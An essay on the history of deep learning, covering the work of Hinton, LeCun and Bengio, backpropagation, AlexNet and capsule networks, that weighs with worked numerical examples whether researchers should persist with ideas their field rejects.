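# Persisting with unfashionable ideas: the deep learning pioneers' lesson for AI researchers

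## How three researchers kept working on neural networks

Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio are computer scientists who worked on neural networks through years when most researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) thought the approach was a dead end. Neural networks have dominated AI since about 2012. Many people, including Hinton, conclude that researchers who believe in an idea should keep working on it even when their field rejects it, because the field may be wrong, as it was about neural networks.

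CIFAR, the Canadian research institute that funded Hinton for decades, quotes him as saying that you should hold on to a belief "until you understand why you are wrong". Whether the history supports even this qualified advice depends on what the three men held on to and what finally made the networks work.

### What a neural network is

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each number by the weight, or strength, of the connection it came through, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function to get its output. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the inputs are the brightness of each pixel and the ten outputs are probabilities, one for each digit. The programmer starts with random weights, runs the network on thousands of labelled examples, and after each one adjusts the weights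 slightly so that the right answer becomes a little more probable. The network learns to recognise a 2 this way, without anyone writing rules for what a 2 looks like.

The difficulty is knowing which way to nudge a weight in the middle. With a single layer of weights this is easy, because each weight acts on an output directly. With several layers, a change to an early weight alters everything downstream. Backpropagation, the algorithm that deals with this, works from the output backwards. It first computes how much the network's error would change if the output of each unit in the last layer rose slightly. That quantity is the unit's gradient. A unit one layer further back affects the error only through the units it feeds, so the chain rule of calculus gives its gradient as a weighted sum of theirs:

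gᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼᵢ · sⱼ · gⱼ

Here wⱼᵢ is the weight from unit i to unit j, gⱼ is the gradient already computed for unit j, and sⱼ is the slope of unit j's function at its current input. Repeating this step carries the gradients back to the first layer. The method then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. One backward sweep takes only a little more computation than running the network forwards, so the method stays practical for very large networks, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best weights. Deep learning means training networks with many layers, nearly always by this method.

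### From Minsky and Papert to backpropagation

The first neural networks had one adjustable layer. Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron, funded by the US military in the late 1950s, connected a 400-pixel camera to eight outputs through 512 adjustable weights (Thomas Haigh, *Between the Booms*, Communications of the ACM). In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about what such machines cannot do.

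Their best-known example is a single unit that should fire when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The unit fires when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold t. It must not fire when both inputs are off, so t is at least zero. It must fire when either input is on alone, so each weight is greater than t. But then the sum of the two weights also exceeds t, and the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are on, so no choice of weights works.

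A second layer of units removes the problem, and Minsky and Papert did not prove otherwise. But in 1969 nobody had a good way to train the second layer, and many people took the book as a refutation of the whole approach. In a 2024 interview for the University of Edinburgh, Hinton recalled fellow students telling him that Minsky and Papert had proved neural networks to be nonsense. He thinks Minsky and Papert assumed that a proper learning algorithm must be guaranteed to find the answer, and implied that no one would find such an algorithm for deeper networks. He grants that no one ever did. Backpropagation has no such guarantee, but the answers it finds turned out to be good enough.

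Hinton had arrived in Edinburgh as a graduate student in 1972. His supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, was an eminent chemist who had taken up neural networks at about forty and gave them up around the time Hinton arrived. A thesis by Terry Winograd had won him over to symbolic AI, the manipulation of explicit symbols and rules, which was what most people then meant by "AI". Winograd's program used this approach to follow typed English instructions about moving toy blocks. Hinton and Longuet-Higgins argued for years, sometimes shouting. Hinton would promise to switch to symbolic AI if he could not make his networks work in six months, then ask for six more when the time was up.

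In his first talk, in 1973, he described a working network that could do recursion (running a procedure inside itself), because colleagues kept telling him that networks never could. The audience wondered why anyone would bother making a network do this.

Hinton did have allies. David Willshaw had built a memory out of network units, Steve Isard took over much of Hinton's supervision, and Aaron Sloman, a visiting fellow, took him seriously and later hired him. Hinton also offers a less flattering explanation for why he was allowed to stay. His father and Longuet-Higgins were both Fellows of the Royal Society, so getting rid of him would have been embarrassing.

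By the time Hinton was finishing his thesis, Britain had almost no academic jobs in AI because of a 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill. Hinton went to San Diego, where the psychologists Don Norman and David Rumelhart thought neural networks were worth considering. In 1982 he moved to Carnegie Mellon University, where Allen Newell, a founder of symbolic AI, worked. Newell did not believe in neural networks, but he was not certain, and he thought it was good for a large department to have one person trying them.

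In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published the paper in *Nature* that made backpropagation widely known. Hinton's demonstration used 112 facts about family trees, each naming a person, a relationship and a relative. He trained a small network on 104 of them to predict the relative from the person and the relationship, and kept the other eight for testing. The network learned to represent each person by six numbers with readable meanings, such as nationality and generation. A referee later told him that this example had got the paper accepted. It showed how a program could learn useful ways of representing things without a programmer putting them in by hand, which was an old question in AI.

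### Success, then a second loss of favour

LeCun spent a year with Hinton, who had moved to Toronto, then joined Bell Labs in 1988. At Bell Labs he developed the convolutional network, which slides one small patch of weights, perhaps five pixels by five, across the whole image instead of giving every connection between a unit and a pixel its own weight. The same weights then detect a stroke wherever it falls, and the network has far fewer weights to learn.

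Bell Labs trained its networks on handwritten ZIP codes from the US Postal Service, and in 1996 the company NCR built the technology into its commercial cheque-reading machines. At one point LeCun's system read more than a tenth of all cheques deposited in the United States, according to the journalist Cade Metz, quoted in *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* in the newsletter Understanding AI. Bengio also worked on the cheque reader. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998), which he co-wrote with LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, describes the methods behind it.

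An AI winter is a period when funding for AI, or interest in it, collapses. The one that began after the mid-1980s hit rule-based programs just as neural networks were coming back, so the common picture of one long winter is wrong. Haigh, who was a student at the time, writes in Communications of the ACM that computer scientists in the mid-1990s saw networks as new and exciting.

Neural networks that could read digits failed on larger and messier images, and they had a reputation for being hard to train reliably. Researchers moved to other statistical methods, especially the support vector machine, which separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Its training problem has a single best solution that an algorithm is certain to find, a guarantee that backpropagation lacks.

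In *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003), Simard, Steinkraus and Platt recalled that in 2000 the organisers of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference had said submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, and those with "support vector machines" more likely. This was only a correlation, and the network papers may have been worse on average. But Simard and colleagues also reported that their convolutional network misread 0.4 per cent of a standard set of handwritten digits, against 0.6 per cent for the best support vector machine in their comparison. Neural networks stayed out of favour for some years. Hinton told VentureBeat that as late as 2007 "it wasn't appropriate to have two papers on deep learning at a conference".

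Bengio was by then at the University of Montreal, where around 2000 he and his colleagues trained a neural network to predict the next word of a text from the few words before it. In doing so, the network learned a list of numbers for each word, and words with similar uses ended up with similar numbers. This work applied the family-trees idea to real English, and today's language models descend from it.

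CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, gave Hinton a fellowship in 1987, which was part of his reason for moving to Canada, and the country's natural sciences research council also supported him. In 2004 Hinton, Bengio and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which Hinton led for ten years and which LeCun joined. Its first summer school, in 2005, had 28 participants, according to Sandusky (2024), in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*. Sandusky was writing for CIFAR, which has an interest in emphasising its early support, but the dates are not in dispute. CIFAR sponsored this small group for eight years before the result that persuaded most other researchers.

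### What had changed by 2012

Two of the things neural networks had lacked came from people who were not working on them. Nvidia made graphics processors for video games, chips that do many simple calculations at once. In 2006 it released CUDA, a platform that let programmers use the chips for other work. Training a neural network consists largely of simple calculations that can run at the same time. In 2009 Hinton told a conference audience of a thousand that the chips would speed up their programs about thirtyfold.

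Neural networks also needed data. Fei-Fei Li, a computer vision researcher at Princeton and then Stanford, set out in 2007 to collect far more labelled photographs than anyone had used before. A mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far". ImageNet, the dataset she published in 2009, had 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories. To attract interest, she turned part of it into an annual contest, with 1,000 categories and more than a million training images. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011, and the results barely improved between the two years.

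Hinton's student Ilya Sutskever saw that a large network trained by backpropagation could win the ImageNet competition. Hinton did not much want to work on it, as he told the computer scientist Tom Mitchell on the podcast *Machine Learning: How Did We Get Here?* LeCun had seen the same opportunity, but the students and postdocs in his laboratory all declined to work on it. In Toronto, another of Hinton's students, Alex Krizhevsky, wrote the code and ran it on two Nvidia cards in his bedroom.

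The contest counted a program as wrong on an image if none of its five best guesses was the correct label. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reported an error rate of 15.3 per cent for the winning entry, soon known as AlexNet. The runner-up's rate was 26.2 per cent. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first been trained on extra ImageNet pictures. Without those two, the error rate was 16.4 per cent, still almost ten points lower than the runner-up's.

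AlexNet contained some new ideas, such as a simpler function inside each unit and dropout, which switches off units at random during training and which Hinton credits with an improvement of about one percentage point. But it was broadly LeCun's 1990s design made much larger. According to Understanding AI, LeCun's 1998 network had seven layers and 60,000 adjustable parameters, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million. In the early 1990s, no chip could have trained a network that size, and there were not enough labelled images to train it on.

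Opponents changed their minds quickly. Hinton says that Jitendra Malik and Andrew Zisserman, two leading vision researchers who had been vigorous critics, looked at the results and told him he had been right. By 2013 nearly the whole field of computer vision had switched to neural networks. Speech recognition had begun to switch earlier. In 2009 two of Hinton's students, George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed, used neural networks to match sounds to speech slightly better than the established technology did, and the research groups at IBM, Microsoft and Google then adopted networks for that job.

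### What the legend leaves out

The three researchers were unfashionable, but they were less isolated than the popular story of three outcasts suggests. Hinton had papers rejected and students he could not get hired, but he had held a professorship since 1982. LeCun had a salary at Bell Labs and colleagues who designed special chips for neural networks. Being unfashionable also had an advantage. Hinton told Mitchell he was lucky that so few professors believed in networks, because the good students who did believe in them had hardly anywhere else to go.

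Other researchers worked on neural networks too. Paul Werbos had described backpropagation in the 1970s, but very few people noticed, and Hinton says that the 1986 version was mainly Rumelhart's idea. Kunihiko Fukushima published a layered vision network in 1980 with a structure similar to LeCun's later one, though he did not train it by backpropagation. In Switzerland, Jürgen Schmidhuber's group worked on networks throughout the years when they were unfashionable, and some months before AlexNet his colleague Dan Cireșan and others reported large improvements on several image collections with convolutional networks. Pattern recognition had long been a separate research community, often in engineering schools, and researchers there kept working on neural networks after the AI textbooks dropped them.

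Hinton persisted for fifty years with a broad idea, that intelligence comes from learning the strengths of connections in a network, but he was much less constant about methods. In the mid-1980s he took his name off the books that would spread backpropagation, because he had decided that Boltzmann machines, networks whose units switch on and off partly at random, were the future. He now calls that a mistake. By the early 1990s he had concluded that most human learning is unsupervised, with no one supplying the right answers, and he spent much of the next two decades on unsupervised methods. One of them, which trained deep networks a layer at a time, helped revive interest in the field from about 2006.

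AlexNet used none of this. It learned from labelled images by plain backpropagation. Andrew Ng had put a lot of work into unsupervised learning at Google because of Hinton's influence, and Hinton later told Ng that he might have misled him. He said that supervised learning had worked but that unsupervised learning, which he still expected to be crucial, had not yet. Whether he was right depends partly on what counts as unsupervised learning. Language models learn from text that nobody has labelled, but in the same conversation Hinton counted predicting the next item in a series as supervised learning, since the next item serves as the label.

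LeCun, by contrast, kept both the programme and the method. The network that won in 2012 was of the kind he had been building since the late 1980s, so if that result vindicated anyone's specific approach, it was his.

Hinton also admits that for a long time he and his allies did not know why their networks were falling short. They had more or less the right algorithm in 1986 but did not realise that they mainly lacked data and computing power. The sceptics of the 1990s were right that the networks of the time could not handle ordinary photographs, but they were wrong about how the same networks would perform at a thousand times the size, which hardly anyone could test then.

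The prizes made the story famous. In March 2019 the three men received the 2018 Turing Award, a million-dollar prize often called the Nobel Prize of computing. Farrow (2019), in *Turing Award honours CIFAR’s ‘pioneers of AI’*, dates their collaboration to the 2004 programme. In October 2024 Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield, a physicist who had built an influential network model of memory. Sandusky quotes CIFAR's president congratulating Hinton on his "scientific leadership and persistence".

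## The case for trusting an unpopular idea

Hinton gave the fullest version of his advice in an interview with Andrew Ng for Ng's online course on deep learning. He thinks creative researchers should read a little, notice something that everyone seems to be doing wrong, work out how to do it right, and keep at it when people tell them it's no good. Most people instead tell new researchers to read for several years before they work on their own ideas, which Hinton allows may suit some of them. A newcomer who persists may be mistaken. Hinton's answer is that researchers with good intuitions should follow them and will eventually succeed, while for those with bad intuitions "it doesn't matter what you do".

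### The argument as a bet

This is a dominance argument. One option dominates another if it is never worse, however the unknown facts turn out, and is better in at least one case. You can then choose it without knowing the facts. The unknown fact here is your research taste, meaning your ability to judge which problems and approaches are worth pursuing before the results are in. With made-up numbers for the value of the work you would produce, the argument looks like this:

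| | Your taste is good | Your taste is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Follow your own idea | 10 | 0 |
| Follow your adviser's idea | 3 | 0 |

Researchers with good taste do better by following their own ideas than by dropping them, and those with bad taste do equally well either way. Following their own ideas therefore makes sense even for researchers who think their taste is probably bad.

The zero in the bottom right-hand corner is too low, because someone who can't tell a promising problem from a hopeless one can still run careful experiments on a problem that somebody else chose. Suppose those experiments are worth 2. If p is the chance that your taste is good, your own idea is worth 10p on average, and your adviser's is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Your own idea is worth more on average only if 10p > 2 + p, so p has to exceed 2/9, or about 22 per cent.

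The threshold depends heavily on how much your own idea could be worth. If it could be worth 100, you need only about a 2 per cent chance of having good taste. So the argument is fairly strong for someone who cares mainly about rare, very large successes, but much weaker for someone whose next job depends on producing 2 instead of 0.

A researcher's taste can also be better on some questions than on others. Hinton's was good enough to keep him working on neural networks, but it also convinced him that Boltzmann machines were how the brain learns, which he now thinks is wrong.

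People can also train their taste. Hinton partly agrees, since he told Ng that you should read enough to start developing intuitions and then trust them. If working on an adviser's problems improves your taste, the table leaves out part of the benefit. With p at 15 per cent, your own idea is worth 1.5 and your adviser's 2.15. If a few years of deference (choosing research by the judgement of more experienced people) raised p to 40 per cent, your own idea would be worth 4 and your adviser's 2.4. The best plan would then be to defer first and switch later, and some alignment researchers advise newcomers to defer for about three years.

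In Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a podcast interview, Hinton says that taste goes bad when people make the fatal mistake of believing everything they are told. In his view, people with good intuitions have a firm picture of the world and reject claims that don't fit it. He admits that the same habit can lead to religious belief, which he considers nonsense, and that it led to his own faith in Boltzmann machines. This admission matters because rejecting whatever doesn't fit protects a bad picture from correction just as well as a good one.

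His advice to students is more cautious than the argument. He told Ng that they should look for an adviser who already shares their beliefs, because one who doesn't care about their topic will give much less useful advice. A student who finds an adviser with shared beliefs hardly faces the choice in the table.

### Is ridicule a good sign?

Hinton went further in the same interview, saying that if you think an idea is really good and other people call it complete nonsense, "then you know you're really onto something".

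Hinton's example is his work with Radford Neal on variational methods, which replace a calculation that is too hard to do exactly with an easier approximation. Neal and Hinton were improving EM, a standard statistical algorithm that alternates between inferring a model's hidden quantities and refitting the model, and they showed that the inference step did not have to be exact. Hinton explained this in a message to a former student, Peter Brown, who showed it to two colleagues. The colleagues replied that Hinton was either drunk or stupid. The idea was sound, although Hinton concedes that he may have explained it badly.

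The qualification "unless you're wrong" followed almost at once in the interview. How much it matters depends on how often experts dismiss good ideas and how often they dismiss bad ones. Suppose that one unusual idea in a hundred is a breakthrough, and that experts dismiss half of all breakthroughs and 90 per cent of bad ideas. Out of 1,000 ideas, they dismiss 5 of the 10 breakthroughs and 891 of the 990 bad ideas. The chance that a dismissed idea is a breakthrough is therefore 5 in 896, or about 0.56 per cent, down from 1 per cent. Even though these experts dismiss half of all breakthroughs, an idea they dismiss is less likely to be one. Dismissal would make a breakthrough more likely only if they dismissed a larger share of breakthroughs than of bad ideas.

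When experts reject nearly everything unfamiliar, their rejection of an idea is only weak evidence against it. Someone with a strong independent reason to believe in the idea can reasonably carry on.

The best reply on Hinton's behalf is that people are already working on the good ideas everyone likes. In the same example, experts approve of 5 breakthroughs and 99 bad ideas, so an approved idea has a 4.8 per cent chance of being a breakthrough, compared with 0.56 per cent for an idea that everyone despises. But suppose ten groups, including yours, are working on each approved idea, and each is equally likely to get there first. Your chance of making the breakthrough is then about 0.48 per cent, slightly lower than if you worked alone on the despised idea. On this reply, ridicule shows that an idea is neglected, which can make it worth a researcher's time even though it is less likely to be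 true.

Hinton was in this position again at the time of the interview. He was working on capsules, small groups of units that each represent one thing in an image together with properties such as its position and orientation. A capsule for a mouth and a capsule for a nose each predict where the whole face should be, and if the predictions agree, the network treats the mouth and nose as parts of one face. Reviewers were rejecting the papers, but Hinton said he would keep pushing. Capsules have not since become a standard part of neural networks.

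### Conviction with some evidence behind it

In *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past*, Ng (2024) offers a more careful version of the advice, based on a different unpopular idea. He recalls that betting on larger neural networks put him on the fringe, and that in about 2008 Bengio advised him to invent better algorithms instead. Ng went ahead because small experiments in his Stanford group supported the idea. A graph by Adam Coates and Honglak Lee showed that a range of models all became more accurate as they got larger. Ng presented it at a CIFAR meeting in 2010, and he calls it the biggest single reason he started Google Brain, Google's deep learning team. He advises following your convictions, "especially if you have data to support your beliefs".

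Spending years on an unpopular idea did not make Bengio a good judge of the next one, and Hinton was no better. Hinton told Sana that when Sutskever kept saying bigger networks would work better, he thought it "a bit of a copout", but he now says Sutskever was basically right. Anyone deciding in 2010 whether to trust Ng over the pioneers would have learned more from the graph than from anyone's reputation.

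Hinton's working method, as he describes it to Sana, is closer to Ng's than his slogans suggest. He looks for something everyone agrees on that feels slightly wrong to him, then tries to write a small program that shows why it is wrong. His example is dropout, a technique used in AlexNet that randomly silences units. Most people expected it to make a network worse, and in the short term it does, but by the end of training the network handles new examples better. If it runs long enough, a small simulation can show this in a way that an argument about intuitions can't.

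In November 2025, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that a "top-down belief" about how things have to be sustains a researcher when the experiments disagree. A researcher who always trusts the data may abandon a correct idea because of a bug.

Neural networks are unusually prone to this problem. A mistake in an ordinary program often makes it crash or print something absurd, but a network with a mistake in its training code will often still train, because the learning algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error as far as it can. If some of the labels are attached to the wrong images, or the weights change too much at each step, the result is usually a mediocre score, which is also what a bad idea produces. Hinton told Ng that weak students report that an idea didn't work when it failed because of some small decision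 they never realised was crucial, whereas a student like Yee Whye Teh could make almost anything work.

Failed experiments should lower your confidence, but by less than they seem to. Suppose each attempt at a right idea has a 70 per cent chance of failing because of bugs and bad settings, and a wrong idea always fails. Each failure then multiplies the odds that the idea is right by 0.7. Someone who starts out 90 per cent confident should be about 86 per cent confident after one failure, 60 per cent after five and 20 per cent after ten. Someone who starts at 50 per cent should be down to 14 per cent after five.

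This calculation assumes that each attempt fails for its own reasons. The neural networks of the 1990s mostly failed on ordinary photographs for the same reason, a lack of data and computing power, so a hundred failures on small computers were little more evidence against them than ten. This helps explain how Hinton and his allies could reasonably persist for so long, although supporters of any idea that keeps failing have a motive to believe the same about it.

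It therefore matters where the top-down belief comes from. Sutskever told Patel that he looks for beauty, simplicity and the right kind of inspiration from the brain, and that he trusts an idea more when it has all three. Boltzmann machines had all three. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), Hinton says that he and Terry Sejnowski found the learning algorithm so elegant that they were convinced it had to be how the brain works. In the 1980s they even agreed to split the money if only one of them won a Nobel Prize for it. But nearly all of AI ended up running on backpropagation, which Hinton calls ordinary and sensible. Beauty may be a reason to spend longer on an idea, but this example counts against treating it as a reason to overrule experiments.

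### When to give up

Hinton's later statements do include a rule for when to stop. In The Singju Post's transcript of his June 2025 appearance on Steven Bartlett's podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, he says that you should not give up on an intuition until you have worked out for yourself why it is wrong. He had said much the same in October 2024, at the press conference covered in the University of Toronto's *In his words* (2024), and to the Nobel Prize interviewer that December. A restatement of the advice reported in June 2026 probably comes from the podcast.

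In these versions he also concedes most of the point about ridicule. He told Bartlett that an intuition is usually wrong if it disagrees with everybody else's, and that he "lucked out" with neural networks. This is hard to reconcile with his claim to Ng that ridicule is the sign of a really good idea. But he also repeated to Bartlett that people with bad intuitions will never achieve anything anyway, so the argument still has its original weak premise.

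The rule is better than no rule because you have to keep looking for the flaw and can't quit merely because you are tired of being laughed at. But it sets no limit on time or money. Hinton's own six-month deadlines as a student kept slipping. An idea can also be a poor use of a career even if its owner can't find an error in it. A researcher who believes a method will work once computers are a thousand times faster may retire before anyone can say why that belief was wrong.

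Hinton had the kind of reason his rule requires. The brain is a network of neurons that learns to do complicated things, so there must be some way for such a network to learn. Critics couldn't deny that a way existed, even though nobody knew what it was. He compares this to continental drift, the theory Alfred Wegener put forward in the early twentieth century. Wegener could point to matching soils and fossils on either side of the Atlantic, glacial scratches in the tropics and coal in the Arctic. Most geologists rejected the theory anyway and, as Hinton tells it, kept it out of textbooks. In both cases, the evidence that the process happened was much better than any explanation of how it worked.

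A reason that you can state and that critics have not answered seems a better basis for trusting an unpopular idea than a strong feeling that the idea is obvious. But it doesn't mean your particular method is the right one, as Boltzmann machines showed.

### What the field gains from its dissenters

Another argument for persistence does not depend on the researcher having good taste. It concerns the division of cognitive labour, the way a field spreads its researchers over rival approaches. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build toy models. Everyone agrees that any one chemist is more likely to succeed with X-rays, so they all use X-rays, and the structure remains unsolved. (James Watson and Francis Crick found the structure of DNA by building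 models, with help from other people's X-ray data.) Although each chemist has chosen sensibly, the result is a poor division of labour for the field.

Moving one researcher from a popular approach to an unpopular one can raise a field's chance of success, because the popular approach has diminishing returns. Suppose ten people on the popular approach have a 60 per cent chance of solving a problem and nine would have a 59 per cent chance, so the tenth adds only one percentage point. If that person moves to a rival approach with a 5 per cent chance, and the two approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.41 × 0.95, or about 39 per cent. The field's chance of success rises from 60 to about 61 per cent, even though the person who moved will probably fail.

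Kitcher works out a general version. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that the popular method and its rival would succeed with unlimited workers, and let k measure how quickly a method benefits from extra workers, so that n people on the popular method have a success chance of p₁(1 − e^(−kn)). For simplicity, Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed. With N researchers in all, the best number to put on the popular method is

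n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

With ten researchers, k = 0.3 and a popular method ten times as promising as its rival, n is 8.8, so one person in ten should work on the rival. The answer changes if a method needs a critical mass of workers to make progress. Kitcher shows that when the workforce is barely large enough for one method, everyone should work on the better one, because a lone dissenter's effort would be wasted.

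Kitcher also uses continental drift as an example, but judges the dissenters more harshly than Hinton does. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force could move continents. If those arguments were as good as they looked, the geologist Alexander du Toit was irrational to keep defending Wegener, even though geology was better off because he did.

Scientists give most of the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. According to the lecture slides *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013), the philosopher Michael Strevens argued in 2003 that this priority rule encourages a useful spread of approaches. Each person working on a crowded approach has a small chance of being first, so some people try less popular ones. Sutskever expects something similar of competing AI agents. He told Patel that copies of himself would add less and less,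 because you want people who think differently.

In the example with ten researchers, though, the prospect of credit isn't quite enough to make someone switch. Each person on the popular approach has about a 6 per cent chance of making the discovery, and the rival offers 5 per cent at most, so anyone who switched would lower their own chance even though the field would gain. If the popular approach grew to fifteen people with a 62 per cent chance between them, each person's share would fall to about 4 per cent, and the rival would start to look attractive.

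Kevin Zollman's 2010 model adds a reason to leave some people on an approach after it has started to look bad. Simulated scientists choose between two methods, test the one they currently prefer, and learn from their own results and their neighbours'. If everyone sees all the results at once, an unlucky early run can turn the whole community against the better method. Nobody then tests it, so no new data can correct the mistake. Zollman found that slower communication can help, because some people keep testing the method for longer. Stubborn people have a similar effect. The 2024 review *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* lists individual inertia, noisy communication and sparse social networks among the mechanisms that keep a group from settling too soon. In the simulations of *Better than Best*, groups whose members sometimes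 copied a solution that was better than their own but not the best available could beat groups whose members always copied the best.

These models are simple, and many of their detailed results depend on the settings. Scientists usually can't tell which settings describe their own field. The benefit of a period of diversity is one of the few findings that hold across many settings.

The diversity has to end at some point, however. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, point out that whatever keeps a field diverse can also stop it from agreeing quickly on a theory that works. With the same numbers as before, if all ten researchers left the popular approach for ten separate rivals, each with a 5 per cent chance, the field's chance of success would fall from 60 per cent to about 40. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division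 of Cognitive Labor*, found that a mixture of mavericks and followers is ideal in many areas of research. Hinton seems to agree. When Sana asked whether AI researchers had put all their eggs in one basket, he said that most people should work on large models because they were going so well, and that it was good that lots of others were doing apparently crazy things.

So the argument based on what benefits the whole field supports having some researchers persist with an unpopular idea, but not advising every researcher to do so. Those who persist don't have to be right, or even believe in the idea. Kitcher distinguishes believing a theory from pursuing it, and thinks a scientist who cares about the field's success should accept that they may sometimes have to work on the weaker theory. In practice, a believer will probably work on it with more energy.

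The field benefits from these long shots, while the individual bears most of the risk. Researchers with permanent jobs can take such bets, but a doctoral student with one chance at an academic career usually can't. An adviser who urges the student to be brave may be giving advice that is good for the field and bad for the student. It would be fairer, and would probably produce more volunteers, if universities and funders carried more of the risk by paying people who pursue unlikely approaches a secure salary and judging them on the quality of their work, whether or not the approach succeeds. Carnegie Mellon carried some of that risk for Hinton, with Newell's approval.

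## Survivorship bias and the record of unpopular bets

The case for persistence relies heavily on people whose ideas succeeded. Hardly anyone interviews researchers who spent thirty years on a rejected idea and turned out to be wrong. Critics of the lesson call this survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions from successes without counting the failures.

Suppose 1,000 researchers each persist with an idea their field has rejected. A hundred of them have good taste and a 10 per cent chance of success. The other 900 have poor taste and a 1 per cent chance. On average, 10 people with good taste succeed, and so do 9 with poor taste. All 19 can truthfully say that everyone told them to stop and that they carried on and succeeded, although nearly half of them were just lucky. Nobody asks the other 981, who could describe the same stubbornness and ridicule.

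You would hear much the same 19 stories whether 100 people had persisted or 100,000. So you can't learn the success rate from the winners' stories, or whether stubbornness had anything to do with the success.

This doesn't make persisting a mistake. The success rate in the example is 1.9 per cent, so if a breakthrough is worth more than about 53 ordinary careers, the thousand people produce more by persisting than by doing ordinary work, even if every failure is worth nothing. Hinton's dominance argument doesn't use a success rate, so the objection doesn't affect it. A single success also shows that most experts in a field can be wrong about an idea for decades.

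Looking at what the winners did next partly avoids the problem, because their later bets are on record before anyone knows how they will turn out. If all 19 winners took up another rejected idea with the same chances as before, each would have about a 6 per cent chance of success, and about one would succeed. That chance is three times the average for the original thousand, but still far too low to justify believing whatever a past winner believes. Hinton and LeCun have both made bets of this kind.

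### Capsule networks

Capsules, the idea Hinton was defending when he spoke to Ng, let the parts of an object predict the whole they belong to. You can picture a capsule's output as an arrow. Its length gives the probability that the part is in the image, and its direction gives the part's properties. The network strengthens the links between parts and wholes whose arrows match, over a few rounds of calculation called routing by agreement. This should produce a tree of parts and wholes for each image.

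Capsule networks got a fair trial. In 2017 Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Hinton published a working version that equalled the best results on a standard set of handwritten digits, used fewer parameters than comparable networks and handled distorted digits better. Journalists called it potentially revolutionary, as Noor recalls in *Are Capsule Networks Still Relevant or Headed for the Trash?*, and many groups tried to improve on it. Hinton was famous by then, so capsules received far more attention than neural networks had in the 1990s.

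Capsule networks did not scale. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) report that the best capsule network labelled 60 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly with a single guess, while the best networks of other kinds managed about 90 per cent. They also looked for the tree of parts and wholes, training 121 versions of the network on small images. In a version with 16 capsules in each of its first four layers, a capsule in the second or third layer sent its output to fewer than two different capsules, on average, across all the images, so the tree was nearly the same whatever the picture showed. About ten of the 16 capsules in the fourth layer had stopped responding to anything, which Mitterreiter and colleagues attribute to gradients that shrink almost to zero before they reach the weights.

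Hinton's own rule is to find this kind of explanation before giving up. But this one applies to the 2017 design and doesn't rule out every way of building capsules. In 2021 Hinton proposed a successor called GLOM, which drops the routing but keeps the tree of parts and wholes.

Meanwhile, ordinary networks got better at handling unusual viewpoints because researchers gave them more data and more layers. Increases in scale, which had earlier revived neural networks, now helped capsules' competitors. Researchers still use capsules on small problems. *Multi-Scale Fruit Capsules* (2026) applies them to collections of about 2,600 to 55,000 fruit photographs, and *Multiple Additive Neural Networks for Structured and Unstructured Data* (2026) uses them because they "work especially well on small datasets".

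On the numbers above, this should lower anyone's opinion of Hinton's taste very little. A past winner has about a 53 per cent chance of having good taste, and one failed bet brings that down to about 50 per cent, because even people with good taste fail nine times in ten.

### The hardware lottery

Capsules may also have been unlucky in their hardware. Sara Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that an idea often wins because it suits the computers and software available at the time, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are one of her main examples. The languages that AI researchers used from the 1960s to the 1980s, such as LISP, suited symbolic programs, and ordinary processors were slow at the arithmetic that networks need. Then the video game industry paid for chips that happened to do that arithmetic well.

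Capsules are another of her examples. She draws on Paul Barham and Michael Isard (2019), who found in *Machine Learning Systems Are Stuck in a Rut* that capsule networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on the specialised chips that deep learning depends on. Those chips are fastest at multiplying large tables of numbers, and routing by agreement doesn't break down neatly into that operation. A researcher with a fixed budget can therefore train a much larger ordinary network than a capsule network. The dead capsules that Mitterreiter and colleagues found suggest that faster chips alone wouldn't have made the design succeed.

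If neural networks succeeded partly because of chips built for video games, as Hooker argues, their success is weaker evidence that Hinton, LeCun and Bengio had unusually good judgement, since none of them planned on the games industry. But her argument also gives researchers whose experiments keep disappointing a better excuse for carrying on, because their ideas may be failing for lack of the right hardware.

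The pioneers' defenders can reply that someone had to keep the idea alive until the hardware came. Graphics chips would have been no use for neural networks in 2009 if nobody had still known how to train one. It is hard to say how long the delay would have been. Several people had invented backpropagation independently, and LeCun's designs were in print, so someone would probably have revived the approach within a few years of the chips becoming cheap. But papers leave out a lot of practical knowledge, which Hinton's students could get from people who had been training networks for twenty years. This argument seems to justify a few people spending their careers on the idea, but it doesn't require hundreds to do so.

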